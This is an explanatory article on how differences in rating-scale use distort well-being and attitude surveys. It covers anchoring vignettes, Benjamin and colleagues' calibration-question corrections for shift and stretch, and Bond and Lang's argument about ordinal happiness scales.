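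The diagnoses support the direction of the correction, because they make it hard to believe that the Dutch are so much more disabled. They provide little evidence about its size, since they are as consistent with a true gap of zero as with one of five points. Kapteyn and colleagues find that once thresholds are equal, people without pain have similar rates of disability in both countries, and a significant difference remains only among those with pain. Pain was the one condition in the model that didn't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, so some of the remaining gap could come from differences in what people call pain. The vignettes also wouldn't correct for any justification bias among people claiming disability benefits.

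### Danes, Italians and the French

In a European survey from the early 2000s, 64% of Danes said they were very satisfied with their lives, compared with 16% of the French. Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues examined such differences in *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* (2011), using data on 5,606 people aged 50 and over in ten countries. Life satisfaction is harder to put into a vignette than back pain because it depends on many things at once. Angelini and colleagues cite work on life satisfaction by Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest as showing that this difficulty doesn't invalidate the method.

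The study used two vignettes. John is 63 and still thinks a lot about his wife, who died two years ago. His children and grandchildren visit regularly, but heart problems have forced him to stop working and he has no money for extras. Carry is a 72-year-old widow with her own house, many friends and an income of about €1,100 a month (adjusted for local prices). She plays bridge and goes on holiday, but has arthritis. Nearly 80% of Danes thought Carry was satisfied or very satisfied with her life, compared with fewer than 40% of the French.

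The table shows how much satisfaction in each country differs from satisfaction in Germany among people with similar health, finances, family and other characteristics. The unit is one standard deviation of the variation in satisfaction that these characteristics don't explain.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.622 | 0.053 |
| Sweden | 0.324 | 0.414 |
| Netherlands | 0.127 | 0.460 |
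| France | −0.192 | 0.287 |
| Czech Republic | −0.247 | −0.448 |
| Italy | −0.456 | −0.076 |

The vignette correction shrinks the gap between Denmark and Italy from 1.078 to 0.130, which is no longer statistically significant. In the model, differences in scale use therefore account for 88% of the original gap. Denmark falls from first to fifth of the ten countries, while France rises from eighth to third and is now significantly ahead of Denmark.

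Angelini and colleagues check their correction against the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, education and national income. The correction raised the rank correlation between satisfaction and the index from 0.584 to 0.900. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because eight of the ten countries had scores between 0.940 and 0.958, so tiny differences in the index determine much of the ranking. France's change in rank alone accounts for nearly half of the improvement. It also isn't clear that the two rankings should agree, especially after the model has adjusted for people's own health, education and income. One reason to ask people about their satisfaction is that it may differ from what such an index measures.

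A deeper difficulty is that satisfaction is a judgment about one's circumstances. Suppose Danes really are more content than the French with a life of bridge, friends and sore joints. They may reasonably expect Carry to be content too, and rate her higher. The model would then correct for generous use of the scale, and so remove a real difference in satisfaction. Angelini and colleagues consider the related objection that John's troubles may seem less serious in a country with a generous welfare state. They reply that countries with similar institutions, such as Sweden and Denmark, still rated the vignettes quite differently. This is evidence against the welfare state explanation, but not against other differences in what people find satisfying.

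They also correlated men's ratings of themselves with their ratings of John. As they narrowed the sample to men whose circumstances were increasingly like John's, the correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.80, although few men were left by the end. This suggests that people in John's position judge him much as they judge themselves, as response consistency requires. But the correlation would also rise if some of these men were truly happier with such a life than others and assumed that John felt as they did.

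### Women's and men's happiness

In surveys around the world, women generally report slightly higher life satisfaction than men, although they tend to have less education, lower incomes and worse self-reported health. Montgomery (2022), in *Reversing the gender gap in happiness*, used vignettes from the Gallup World Poll in 102 countries to test whether the difference is real.

According to Gallup's *Research Demystifies the Gender Gap in Life Satisfaction*, women gave every vignette a significantly higher rating than men did, whether the person described was a man or a woman. Each respondent rated six vignettes. One described a happily married woman of 40 with a median income for her country and severe back pain that keeps her awake at night. Another described a single man of 25 who has few friends, earns half the median income and worries about losing his job.

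Montgomery gave figures from an earlier version of the study, with about 46,000 people in 103 countries. On a scale from 1 to 5, women rated their own lives 2.98 on average and men rated theirs 2.95. After the correction, women's average was about 0.015 below men's. Women had rated the vignettes about 0.04 higher than men had, according to a version of the account for the USC Schaeffer Center, and subtracting that from the raw gap of 0.03 puts women slightly behind.

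These numbers are very small. The raw gap isn't trivial, since it corresponds to moving up about five percentage points in a country's income distribution, but a small failure of the assumptions would change the sign of the corrected gap. The reversal disappears if women rate strangers' lives 0.015 points more kindly than men do, relative to how they rate their own.

The outside evidence is mixed. Women were more likely than men to report pain, worry, sadness, stress and anger on the previous day, which fits the corrected result. But they were also more likely to report smiling or laughing, and all these answers are self-reports too. Kaiser, Muggleton and colleagues (2025), in *Two paradoxes in women's well-being*, discuss another explanation, that women may have lower expectations about pay and careers and so be more satisfied with what they get. In that case, their higher satisfaction would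 be real. The lower expectations might also lead them to rate the people in the vignettes higher, and the correction would then wrongly remove a real difference, as in the example of Danes who are content with Carry's life.

The reversal doesn't appear everywhere. Among the older Europeans whom Angelini and colleagues studied, women were 0.159 units more satisfied than men in similar circumstances before the correction and 0.133 units more satisfied after it, a reduction of about a sixth. Kaiser and colleagues report that vignette corrections often reduce the gap, but that researchers haven't agreed on what causes the gap. They also cite recent work suggesting that women in Europe and the United States no longer report higher satisfaction than men, especially since the COVID-19 pandemic.

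Montgomery's other findings depend less on the correction. The effects of income, education and marital status on life satisfaction had the same direction after the correction, so earlier research on those questions seems fairly safe from this problem.

### Attitudes and achievement in PISA

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in many countries and asks them about school. Within a country, students with more positive attitudes to a subject usually do better in it, but students in countries with better results in a subject report less positive attitudes to it. *Cross-Cultural Comparative Questionnaire Issues* (Kyllonen, Burrus and colleagues, 2010) describes this reversal as a problem in every round of PISA up to then.

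Differences in scale use could produce this reversal. Suppose that students in a high-scoring country have an average interest in maths of 60, but set strict standards for themselves and report 25 points less than they feel. Students in a low-scoring country have a true average of 45 and report only 5 points less. The reported averages are then 35 and 40, so interest appears lower in the country where it is actually higher. Within each country, everyone subtracts the same amount, so students with more interest still report more.

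PISA tried vignettes in its 2012 round. In a field trial with 200 to 1,000 students from each country, the correction turned the negative correlations across countries positive and strengthened the positive correlations across students. *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports* (He, Buchholz and Klieme, 2017) then analysed the main survey answers of 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions.

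Students rated three hypothetical teachers on how much they cared about their students' learning, and three on how well they controlled the class. The most supportive teacher sets maths homework every other day and always returns the answers before examinations. The least supportive sets homework once a week and never returns the answers in time. Each student then rated their own maths teacher, and the researchers recoded that rating by its position among the vignette ratings.

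Correction changed the rankings a great deal. On the raw ratings, the five places with the most supportive teachers were Albania, Kazakhstan, Jordan, Singapore and Indonesia. After correction with two vignettes, they were Shanghai, Hong Kong, Macao, Singapore and Taiwan. The relationships with maths scores and teaching methods also changed. The table shows standardised regression coefficients, which give the change in one measure, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation change in the other.

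| | Raw ratings | Two vignettes | Three vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher support and maths score | −0.020 | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| Classroom management and maths score | 0.047 | 0.114 | 0.184 |
| Classroom management and student-oriented teaching | 0.058 | −0.009 | −0.051 |

He and colleagues consider the corrected results more plausible, because good teaching should help students learn and keeping order should be harder in a class where students participate more actively. Test scores don't depend on how students use a rating scale, so they look like the kind of outside evidence that the satisfaction studies lack.

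Unfortunately, the correction can create such a relationship by itself. Von Davier, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of Vignette Scoring on Reliability and Validity of Self-Reports*, found that it can raise correlations and estimates of reliability even when the self-ratings are random numbers unrelated to anything. A simple subtraction shows why. If *y* is a student's rating of their own teacher, *v* is their rating of a vignette and *m* is their maths score, then

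Cov(*y* − *v*, *m*) = Cov(*y*, *m*) − Cov(*v*, *m*).

If *y* is random, the first term on the right is zero, but the second need not be. Any relation between the corrected rating and maths then comes from the vignette ratings. Reliability can rise for a similar reason. Correcting several answers with the same vignette ratings gives them something in common, so they agree more closely.

In PISA, the more a country's students disagreed that the least supportive teacher in the vignettes cared about learning, the higher the country's average maths score, with a correlation of 0.652. The correlation was 0.717 for the teacher with the least control of the class. Students in high-scoring countries may have stricter standards, as the method assumes. But strict students might be expected to mark down the best teacher in each set too, and the correlations for those teachers were only 0.080 and 0.035.

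Differences in how carefully students read could explain this pattern equally well. For the support vignettes, students who put the teachers in an unexpected order had lower maths scores, averaging 454 against 481. The share who did so ranged from 11% in Russia to 63% in Albania. A student who misreads the description of a bad teacher and rates that teacher well will look like a generous rater, and the correction will lower the rating of their own teacher. The treatment of ties and reversals may have added to the problem. When a student's answers allowed a range of codes, the analysis of maths scores used the highest, which seems to have meant the *least* support, because the questionnaire gave higher numbers to disagreement. Weaker students were more likely to reverse the vignettes, so this choice alone could have produced some of the positive relationship with maths.

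He and colleagues also tested whether the corrected ratings were more comparable between countries. The strictest standard, scalar invariance, requires students with the same level of teacher support to give the same answers on average wherever they live. When they treated the answers as ordered categories, the corrected ratings of teacher support met this standard, but the raw ones did not. The corrected ratings of classroom management met it only marginally, in one of four versions of the correction. When they treated the answers as evenly spaced numbers, neither set of corrected ratings met it.

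They then swapped the vignettes, correcting the answers about support with the vignettes about teachers who differed in classroom control, and vice versa. Both sets of corrected ratings met the standard again. But across students, scores corrected with the right vignettes correlated only 0.44 to 0.48 with scores corrected with the wrong ones. Meeting the standard therefore can't show that a correction has found the right level for each student or country. The result is also evidence against using one set of vignettes to correct many different questions, as some researchers had proposed. *A Note on Construct Validity of the Anchoring Method in PISA 2012* raises a similar concern about 12 of the survey's scales, because the corrected answers had different underlying dimensions from the original ones.

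## Calibration questions and each person's shift and stretch

In PISA, students' corrected scores depended a good deal on which vignettes the researchers used, which suggests that people use a scale somewhat differently for different topics. But if some of a person's habits carry over to every topic, researchers can measure them with questions that have nothing to do with the person's life. Benjamin and colleagues built a correction on this idea, using what they call calibration questions. People answer these on an ordinary rating scale without physical units, and the true answer should be the same for everyone. One kind of calibration question is the anchoring vignette, and the other shows everyone the same picture.

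### Grey circles and imagined lives

In one of the visual questions, respondents see a grey circle and answer "How dark is this circle?" on a slider from 0 ("Lowest level possible") to 100 ("Highest level possible"). In others, they rate how curvy a line is, or how large a region is on the map of a fictional continent. The researchers avoided pictures that people might see as good or bad, and properties with a natural unit, such as the percentage of a circle that is shaded.

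The vignettes describe situations in the respondent's own life, unlike those of King and colleagues, which describe other people. They cover the ability to remember things, access to information, and surroundings free of crime and violence. Respondents had to imagine that the rest of their life was unchanged.

Each screen showed three questions of the same kind, at a low, medium and high level. The answers show how high people rate and how far apart they place their ratings. The researchers avoided extreme levels because someone who gives a rating of 100 can't go any higher. The main survey had nine visual questions, nine vignettes and 33 questions about the respondent's well-being over the past year. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, answered the calibration questions first.

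Benjamin and colleagues recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, between June and December 2022. Of the 5,970 who finished the survey, 3,358 passed the quality checks and answered the demographic questions needed for the analysis. These 3,358 were younger and better educated than the American population. Strict checks remove many careless answers, so the same questions may well give noisier answers in an ordinary survey.

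### What the method assumes

The method assumes that everyone ranks the possible states in the same order. This is plausible for memory, since most people would agree that forgetting a name once a month is better than forgetting one every day. It's less plausible for life satisfaction, where one person may prefer a successful career with few friends and another may prefer the reverse. No adjustment for scale use can reconcile their rankings.

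The researchers then make the stronger assumption that any person's ratings are a linear function of anyone else's, with a positive slope. If the average rater's 50, 60 and 70 correspond to 46, 60 and 74 for someone else, the average rater's 80 must correspond to 88. The assumption is about how two people's ratings relate to each other, so everyone's reporting function could still share the same curve. The data support it fairly well. When Benjamin and colleagues plotted one demographic group's average ratings of the 18 calibration questions against another's, the points lay close to a straight line, with correlations of 0.95 or more. Individual answers were much noisier, but in a follow-up survey where people answered many more questions, the relationships between individuals' ratings also looked straight.

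Everyone must also be judging the same state. This is most plausible for the pictures, although screen brightness varies. It's less plausible for vignettes, because readers may fill in missing details from their own lives or, as Deaton argued, fail to imagine a life very different from theirs. Respondents ranked the three questions in a set as the designers intended in only 68.4% of cases. Random error or real disagreement could explain the rest.

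Another assumption, generalized response consistency, is that a person's scale use for a well-being question at a given level matches their average scale use for calibration questions at that level. King and colleagues' response consistency is the special case in which all the calibration questions are vignettes about the same topic. The general version lets researchers use grey circles to correct happiness ratings, but it fails if people have rating habits specific to happiness.

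Under this assumption, a person's mood can affect both their well-being and how they use the scale. Suppose a good mood makes a woman truly five points happier and also adds eight points to every rating she gives, including those of circles. Her happiness rating rises by 13 and her circle ratings by eight, so subtracting the second change from the first leaves the real improvement of five.

Finally, a person's response errors on one question must be independent of their errors on other questions, their stretch, their true level of well-being and characteristics such as income. It does no harm if people occasionally misjudge a circle, but if satisfied people tend to picture the life in a vignette as better than it is, the correction removes some of their real satisfaction.

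### Shift and stretch around a centre of 60

The latent level has no natural units, so the model expresses a state as the rating the average rater would give it, *w*. Apart from errors, a person with shift *α* and stretch *β* reports

*R* = 60 + *α* + *β*(*w* − 60).

Suppose Rosa has a shift of +5 and a stretch of 1.4, and Hugo has a shift of −5 and a stretch of 0.6. If both are in a state worth 70, Rosa reports 60 + 5 + 1.4 × 10 = 79 and Hugo reports 60 − 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 61.

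| Average rater | Rosa | Hugo | Rosa minus Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 37 | 43 | −6 |
| 55 | 58 | 52 | 6 |
| 60 | 65 | 55 | 10 |
| 70 | 79 | 61 | 18 |
| 80 | 93 | 67 | 26 |

The difference between their ratings depends on how good the state is, and it changes sign for poor states. A correction that works for a question with an average of 70 may therefore be wrong for one with an average of 55.

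The same rules could take the earlier form *R* = *a* + *bh*, with *a* = −19 for Rosa and +19 for Hugo. But *a* describes how each would rate the worst possible state, so these values make Rosa look like the harsher rater, although she gives higher ratings over most of the scale. Benjamin and colleagues therefore measure the shift at the point where shift and stretch are uncorrelated across people. This point was 59.90 in their sample (standard error 1.13) and could differ in another.

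The full model adds two kinds of error. For person *i* and question *j*, with *γ* as the centre,

*R*ᵢⱼ = *γ* + *α*ᵢ + *β*ᵢ(*w*ᵢⱼ − *γ* + *ε*ᵢⱼ) + *η*ᵢⱼ.

The perception error *ε* arises when someone judges the state, for example if they see a circle as darker than others do. The "trembling-hand" error *η* arises when they give the answer, perhaps because they stop the slider in the wrong place. *η* also includes any habit that applies to just one question.

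To estimate a person's shift and stretch, the researchers calculate the sample's average rating of each calibration question and fit a straight line relating the person's ratings to those averages. If three circles have average ratings of 40, 60 and 80, and Rosa rates them 37, 65 and 93, her stretch is the slope of the line, (93 − 37)/(80 − 40) = 1.4. The line passes through 65 where the average rating is 60, so her shift is +5. The method needs at least two calibration questions, but with only two, one mistaken rating can greatly change the slope.

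### Why the correction applies to groups

It seems natural to run the formula backwards and correct each person's score:

*w* = 60 + (*R* − 60 − *α*)/*β*.

With his true shift and stretch, Hugo's report of 61 becomes 60 + 6/0.6 = 70, the correct score. But even with 18 calibration questions, the standard error of an individual's estimated stretch was 0.27 on average. If the researchers estimate Hugo's stretch at 0.87 instead of 0.6, his corrected score is 67. At 0.33 it is 78, and at 0.05 it is 180. These errors don't cancel out in a large sample, because underestimating the stretch changes the corrected score more than overestimating it by the same amount.

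Perfect estimates of shift and stretch wouldn't solve the problem either. Trembling-hand error had a standard deviation of about 16 points, and dividing by Hugo's stretch would turn a 16-point slip into a 27-point error.

Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct statistics about groups, such as an average or the relationship between satisfaction and income. None of their estimators divides by an individual's estimated stretch.

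A raw average is off by the covariance between stretch and level, Cov(*β*, *w*), because people with larger stretches influence it more. In this sample, people with higher well-being tended to have slightly smaller stretches, so the raw averages were mostly a little too low. The recommended method estimates how well-being varies with stretch and then averages over the distribution of stretches. For life satisfaction, this raised the average from 65.9 to 66.9.

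To study how well-being varies with income or marriage, the researchers calculate a benchmark for each person. It is the rating that person would give to a state at the sample's average level *h*:

*B*ᵢ(*h*) = 60 + *α*ᵢ + *β*ᵢ(*h* − 60).

For a state worth 66.9, Rosa's benchmark is 74.7 and Hugo's is 59.1. Everyone's benchmark is for the same state, so the benchmarks differ only because of scale use and estimation error. If married people's benchmarks are two points higher than unmarried people's, the researchers subtract two points from the gap in satisfaction between the groups, because that much of it comes from how they use the scale.

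Subtracting a benchmark removes a person's shift but leaves *β*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *h*), so people with large stretches still have more influence on the result. This could bias the comparison if, say, high stretch goes with high satisfaction among married people but not among single people. The researchers also used a second estimator that allows for such patterns and got similar results.

For variances and for relationships between two well-being questions, they recommend a maximum-likelihood model that estimates everything together. This model requires stronger assumptions, including that shifts, stretches and levels of well-being jointly follow a normal distribution.

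### How much people differed

The standard deviation was 7.87 points for shift and 0.29 for stretch, so about 95% of stretches lay between 0.4 and 1.6. Rosa and Hugo are therefore fairly typical. If two randomly chosen people rated the same state near the centre of the scale, the difference between their ratings would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, even without random error.

Characteristics such as age, income, education, marital status and religious attendance explained only 7% of the variance in shift and 14% of the variance in stretch. CHOPIT, which relies on such characteristics, would therefore miss most of the differences in shift and stretch between individuals.

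To find out how much of a person's scale use is general, the researchers used 388 calibration questions on 60 topics from the follow-up survey. According to *Web Appendix for "What Do People Want?"* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the survey had 30 parts and paid a $15 bonus for completing them all. The 701 people in this analysis were therefore unusually persistent. For each topic, the researchers estimated how well people's scale use on all the other topics predicted their scale use on that one. General scale use accounted for 56% of the variance for states worth 70 and 60% for states worth 54, so correcting for it alone will leave much of the variance uncorrected.

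When the researchers excluded the pictures and the vignettes about matters such as government corruption, the share rose to about 76%. People may use the scale more similarly for different aspects of their own lives than for circles. Or the vignettes may share a bias, for example if people fill in missing details from their own situation, which would make scale use look more general than it is.

Among 2,472 people who answered the 18 questions twice, shifts were much less stable over seven weeks than stretches. Perception errors were almost perfectly persistent (99.7%), so people who saw a circle as unusually dark the first time saw it that way again. Trembling-hand errors hardly persisted (3.2%). Since so much of the shift is temporary, it makes sense to ask the calibration questions in the same session as the questions they are meant to correct.

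The habits seem to extend beyond sliders. People who gave high ratings to the calibration questions also tended to report higher well-being in eight other answer formats, including yes-or-no questions and scales from 0 to 10. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.54, though real differences in well-being could explain part of them if people drew on their own lives to fill in details missing from the vignettes.

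### Life satisfaction and anxiety

The correction mattered more for some questions than others. The table shows regression coefficients for life satisfaction and for "not feeling anxious", where a higher rating means less anxiety. Each coefficient is the difference in points on the 0–100 scale associated with one characteristic, holding the others constant.

| | Life satisfaction, raw | Corrected | Not anxious, raw | Corrected |
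|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 9.7 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Religious attendance, per step | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Log of household income | 5.1 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Unemployed | −8.3 | −9.2 | −7.7 | −7.0 |

Attendance has six levels, from "never" to "more than once a week". On the raw ratings, people at the top level are about nine points less anxious than those at the bottom, but the correction removes half of that difference. For life satisfaction, it removes only about a sixth.

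The estimates of shift and stretch explain why. Each step up in attendance goes with a 0.66-point higher shift and a 0.04 lower stretch. A smaller stretch pulls ratings toward the centre of the scale. Average life satisfaction is 66.9, about seven points above the centre, so the smaller stretch offsets part of the shift, leaving 0.66 − 0.04 × 6.9 ≈ 0.4. The average for not feeling anxious is 54.0, six points below the centre, so the smaller stretch adds to the shift, giving 0.66 + 0.04 × 6.0 ≈ 0.9. Apart from rounding, these are the amounts the correction subtracts. Married people also have higher shifts and smaller stretches, so their correction is also larger for not feeling anxious than for life satisfaction. Unemployed people mainly have larger stretches, so their correction is slightly larger for life satisfaction.

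Benjamin and colleagues describe this as much less heterogeneity in scale use near the average for life satisfaction. That seems true only of differences *between groups*. By their own estimates of shift and stretch, individuals' ratings of the same state have a standard deviation of about eight points at both levels, so the small changes in the life satisfaction coefficients don't mean that people use the scale alike near the average.

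### Variance and noise

The correction had a much larger effect on the variance of well-being, which researchers use to measure how unequally it is distributed. The maximum-likelihood model reduced the variance from 662 to 274 for life satisfaction and from 830 to 370 for not feeling anxious. Effects expressed in standard deviations of the raw ratings, as is common in psychology, will therefore look too small by a factor of about 1.5.

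But only about a fifth of the reduction comes from differences in scale use, or roughly 12% of the original variance for life satisfaction. The rest comes from response errors. The researchers couldn't measure these separately for the well-being questions, because each person's true level is unknown, so they assumed the errors were as large as for the calibration questions. When they instead used repeated answers to the well-being questions to remove only temporary error, the variance fell by about half as much. Repeated answers can't distinguish a lasting misjudgment of one's own life from a real difference in satisfaction, so the rest of the reduction depends on how well errors on the circles and vignettes indicate errors in judging a life.

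Stretch can also create misleading correlations between answers. Someone with a stretch of 1.3 adds about eight points to their answer on a question that averages 86, such as having enough to eat, and subtracts more than two on one that averages 52, such as the absence of stress. If many people stretch their answers to varying degrees, their answers to questions with high averages will be correlated even if the questions have nothing else in common.

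Benjamin and colleagues think they found an example of this in a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain why answers to many questions correlate. In the raw data, a question's loading on the second factor correlated at 0.67 with its average rating, which suggests that the factor mostly reflected stretch. After correction, the second factor was most closely related to local safety and clean air, which sounds more like a real aspect of people's lives.

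### A test with height and weight

Like Oswald, the researchers tested their method on height. Respondents rated their height on the 0–100 scale and gave it in feet and inches. If the correction removed all the distortion and error, and people judged themselves against the same standard, regressing one standardised measure on the other would give a coefficient of 1. Correction raised the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. It also improved the results of similar comparisons for air quality, crime and family finances.

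These increases overstate how much correcting for scale use helped. The corrected coefficient has a smaller standard deviation in its denominator because the model removes response error as well as differences in scale use. If the variance of the height ratings fell by the same proportion as that of life satisfaction, the smaller denominator alone would raise the coefficient from 0.49 to about 0.76. The result suggests that the model removes about the right amount of total variation, but it is weaker evidence that the model correctly identifies generous and strict raters.

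### Why vignettes track well-being more closely than pictures

People who gave the pictures higher average ratings also reported slightly higher well-being across the 33 questions, and people who spread out their picture ratings more also spread out their ratings of their own lives slightly more. Both correlations were 0.12. Benjamin and colleagues see this as evidence of general scale use, since the darkness of a circle has nothing to do with how someone's life is going. The correlations for the vignettes were much higher, at 0.39 for averages and 0.46 for spread.

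One explanation is that the vignettes measure the more relevant rating habits. Someone may be cautious about calling a circle very dark but generous when rating anything about their life. A correction based on pictures would then leave much of the bias in their life ratings uncorrected.

The other explanation is that the vignettes are biased. A short description of someone's memory leaves out nearly everything else about their life, and the instructions told respondents to fill in the rest from their own lives. A happy person may therefore imagine a better life than an unhappy person does and rate it higher. Vignette ratings would then correlate with well-being even if everyone used the scale the same way, and correcting for them could remove real differences.

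The researchers tested part of this in the follow-up survey with similar vignettes about *other people's* lives, without the instruction to fill in details. The correlations with well-being were nearly identical. They infer that people fill in the gaps to about the same extent with or without the instruction. But the result would be the same if people hardly filled them in either way, so the test is inconclusive.

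The correlation for spread is harder to attribute to filled-in details. A happy person who imagines a better life should rate all three memory vignettes higher, which raises their average without moving them further apart. People whose lives are good in some respects and bad in others might fill in the vignettes just as unevenly, but only the vignettes about crime matched one of the 33 questions about their own lives. So the high correlation for spread probably reflects some habits that pictures don't capture. The correlation for averages could easily have both causes.

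### Evaluations of the study

The Unjournal commissioned two expert evaluations of the study because well-being ratings increasingly influence which charities donors support. In the resulting *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati both gave the study 95 out of 100 overall.

Kaiser's main concern was that no single calibration question may satisfy all the assumptions. Different people are more likely to perceive a circle the same way than a description of a life, but each person is more likely to use the scale consistently when rating a described life and their own than when rating a circle and their own life. He also wanted a comparison with the hierarchical ordered probit models used for vignettes, such as CHOPIT, whose assumptions are neither strictly weaker nor stronger than those behind calibration questions. He thought it was good news for the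 field that the life satisfaction results changed little, if this holds up in other countries and in surveys with better samples.

The main survey had 18 calibration questions, whereas an ordinary survey would have room for two or three. Prati worried that even two could be a substantial burden. He thought this burden may be a crucial reason why anchoring vignettes haven't spread more widely in 20 years. Benjamin and colleagues had found no detectable bias in simulations of their recommended estimators, but simulated respondents don't get tired or skip questions. In their reply to the evaluations, they promised to consider how few calibration questions a survey can use.

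### New results from a representative sample

Benjamin presented a revised version of the study in March 2026, at a workshop covered in The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026). It uses data on about 10,000 people from the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative internet panel. It has only six calibration questions, three with pictures and three with vignettes about life satisfaction itself. The correction now estimates each person's shift and stretch, calculates their benchmark, and then regresses the benchmarks on characteristics such as income to find out how much to adjust each coefficient.

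| | Raw | Corrected with life satisfaction vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Log income | 3.65 | 5.93 |
| Unemployed | −5.83 | −7.21 |
| Married | 5.21 | 5.47 |

In the earlier study, correction left the income coefficient for life satisfaction unchanged. In the newer study, correction raises it by more than 60%, which makes Kaiser's finding less reassuring. The studies used different samples and different calibration questions, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two is responsible.

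The increase means that people with higher incomes rated the same vignettes lower. They may have stricter standards for what counts as high satisfaction, in which case the correction is right. But respondents were asked how satisfied they would be if the situation described their own life. A wealthy person might truly be less satisfied with a modest life than a poor person would be, and the correction would then exaggerate the effect of income.

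Economists use such coefficients to estimate how much extra income would make up for things like unemployment. Ori Heffetz, one of the researchers, said that correction could change this amount by a factor of five, which would matter a lot to a charity's funders. The coefficients in the table imply a much smaller change. If the logarithm is natural, a person would need exp(5.83/3.65) ≈ 4.9 times their income to make up for unemployment before correction, and exp(7.21/5.93) ≈ 3.4 times after it. The factor of five must come from a different calculation.

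According to The Unjournal, Benjamin also said that filling in details from one's own life does not invalidate the method unless people ignore the vignette completely. The formula for two vignettes shows how this could be true. Suppose a man's own level is 80 and the vignettes describe levels of 40 and 60. If he fills in a quarter of each hypothetical life from his own, he perceives levels of 50 and 65. His position relative to the vignettes is (80 − 50)/(65 − 50) = 2, the same as it would be without any filling in, (80 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 2. If he ignored the vignettes and rated his own life each time, the formula would give zero divided by zero.

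The benchmark method is more easily biased when people fill in part of the picture from their own lives, because it subtracts a benchmark but doesn't divide by the stretch. If everybody filled in a quarter of the picture this way, the method would shrink all the differences in satisfaction by a quarter but leave their ratios unchanged. If rich people filled in more than poor people, the ratios could be wrong too.

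The new data also include height and weight. Correction raised the correlation between subjective and objective height from 0.49 to 0.60, and between subjective and objective weight from 0.23 to 0.51. Kaiser called such increases strong evidence that the correction improves subjective measurement in some way. He was more concerned about experiments, because researchers know very little about whether cash, psychotherapy or bed nets change how people use the scale.

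Random assignment gives the treated and untreated groups similar shifts and stretches at the start, so an experiment needs no correction for an average difference in scale use unless the treatment changes how people use the scale. Even then, Benjamin and colleagues point out that people with large stretches have more influence on the estimated effect. If a treatment improves Rosa's life by ten points and does nothing for Hugo, the average improvement is five points, but their average rating will rise by seven.

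## Whether the steps of a scale are equal and stay the same over time

Calibration questions convert everyone's ratings to the average rater's scale, but they can't show whether the steps on that scale are equal. Suppose everyone has a satisfaction level between 0 and 100 and reports its square root as a rating from 0 to 10. Two people who both answer 7 then have the same level, 49, so their ratings are comparable. But moving from 3 to 4 takes a gain of 7 units (from 9 to 16), while moving from 7 to 8 takes 15 (from 49 to 64). Judged by the ratings, a charity that moves two people from 3 to 4 does twice as much good as one that moves one person from 7 to 8, although it adds slightly less satisfaction (14 units rather than 15).

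### Bond and Lang's argument

In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, the economists Bond and Lang (2019) argue that surveys with a few ordered answers can hardly ever show which of two groups is happier on average. They grant, for the sake of argument, that everyone has the same reporting function. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Happiness varies continuously, so people who all answer "pretty happy" can still differ in how happy they are.
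2. Happiness has an order but no known unit. Any set of numbers that gives happier states higher values describes it equally well, so we may apply any increasing transformation.
3. A group keeps the higher average under every such transformation only if it is ahead at every level. Whatever level we pick, at least as large a share of that group must be above it. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.
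4. Researchers usually assume that happiness follows a normal distribution in each group. Two normal distributions with different spreads always cross, so neither group is ahead at every level.
5. The estimated spreads of two groups are practically never identical.

Some increasing transformation will therefore reverse the ranking. The percentages below come from Bond and Lang's 2016 draft of the paper. The estimated means and standard deviations are on a scale where the threshold between the lowest two answers is 0 and the threshold between the highest two is 1.

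| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |
| Estimated mean | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Estimated standard deviation | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Mean after the transformation | −0.75 | −0.77 |

Group B looks happier, but its larger spread gives it more people at the very bottom. Replacing every level *x* with −exp(−2*x*) keeps everyone in the same order but makes differences among unhappy people count for more. The step from −1 to 0 becomes 6.4 and the step from 0 to 1 becomes 0.9. Group A then has the higher mean.

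More generally, if we replace *x* with −exp(−*cx*), a group with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* gets a new mean of −exp(−*cμ* + *c*²*σ*²/2). The ranking reverses once *c* exceeds

2(*μ*_B − *μ*_A) / (*σ*_B² − *σ*_A²),

which is about 1.75 here. Bond and Lang consider values of *c* up to 2 plausible, because happiness would then be no more skewed than income is.

Such transformations can greatly change results from real data. Among 57 countries, Ghana was one of the five happiest when happiness was assumed to be normally distributed. It came first when Bond and Lang stretched out the top of the scale (*c* = 2) and 55th when they stretched out the bottom by the same amount. The finding that married Americans are happier than those who have never married did survive.

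Bond and Lang also tested the Easterlin paradox, which is that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, yet countries don't seem to become happier as they grow richer. According to their 2018 appendix, American happiness fell slightly as incomes rose between 1973 and 2006. Stretching the bottom of the scale with a *c* of only about 0.68 made the relationship between income and happiness positive, but making it statistically significant at the 5% level required a *c* of 2.25.

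### Replies to the argument

In the example, Group B has fewer people than Group A in the lowest category and more in the highest, so it has the higher average however we number the three answers, as long as the numbers rise. The reversal comes entirely from differences within the categories, which nobody observed. The fitted normal curves put about 1.0% of Group B and 0.6% of Group A below −1, and the transformation gives those few people a lot of weight. With only three answers, a normal curve can fit any group that uses all of them, so we can't use the data to check whether the curve has the right shape.

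Bond and Lang can reply that ordered probit already assumes a normal curve, so either its results are reversible or the model is wrong. Without assuming a normal curve or any other distribution, Group B would be certain to rank higher only if nobody in Group B chose the lowest answer, nobody in Group A chose the highest, and at least as many people in Group B chose the highest as people in Group A chose the middle. None of the nine topics in the appendix met all three conditions.

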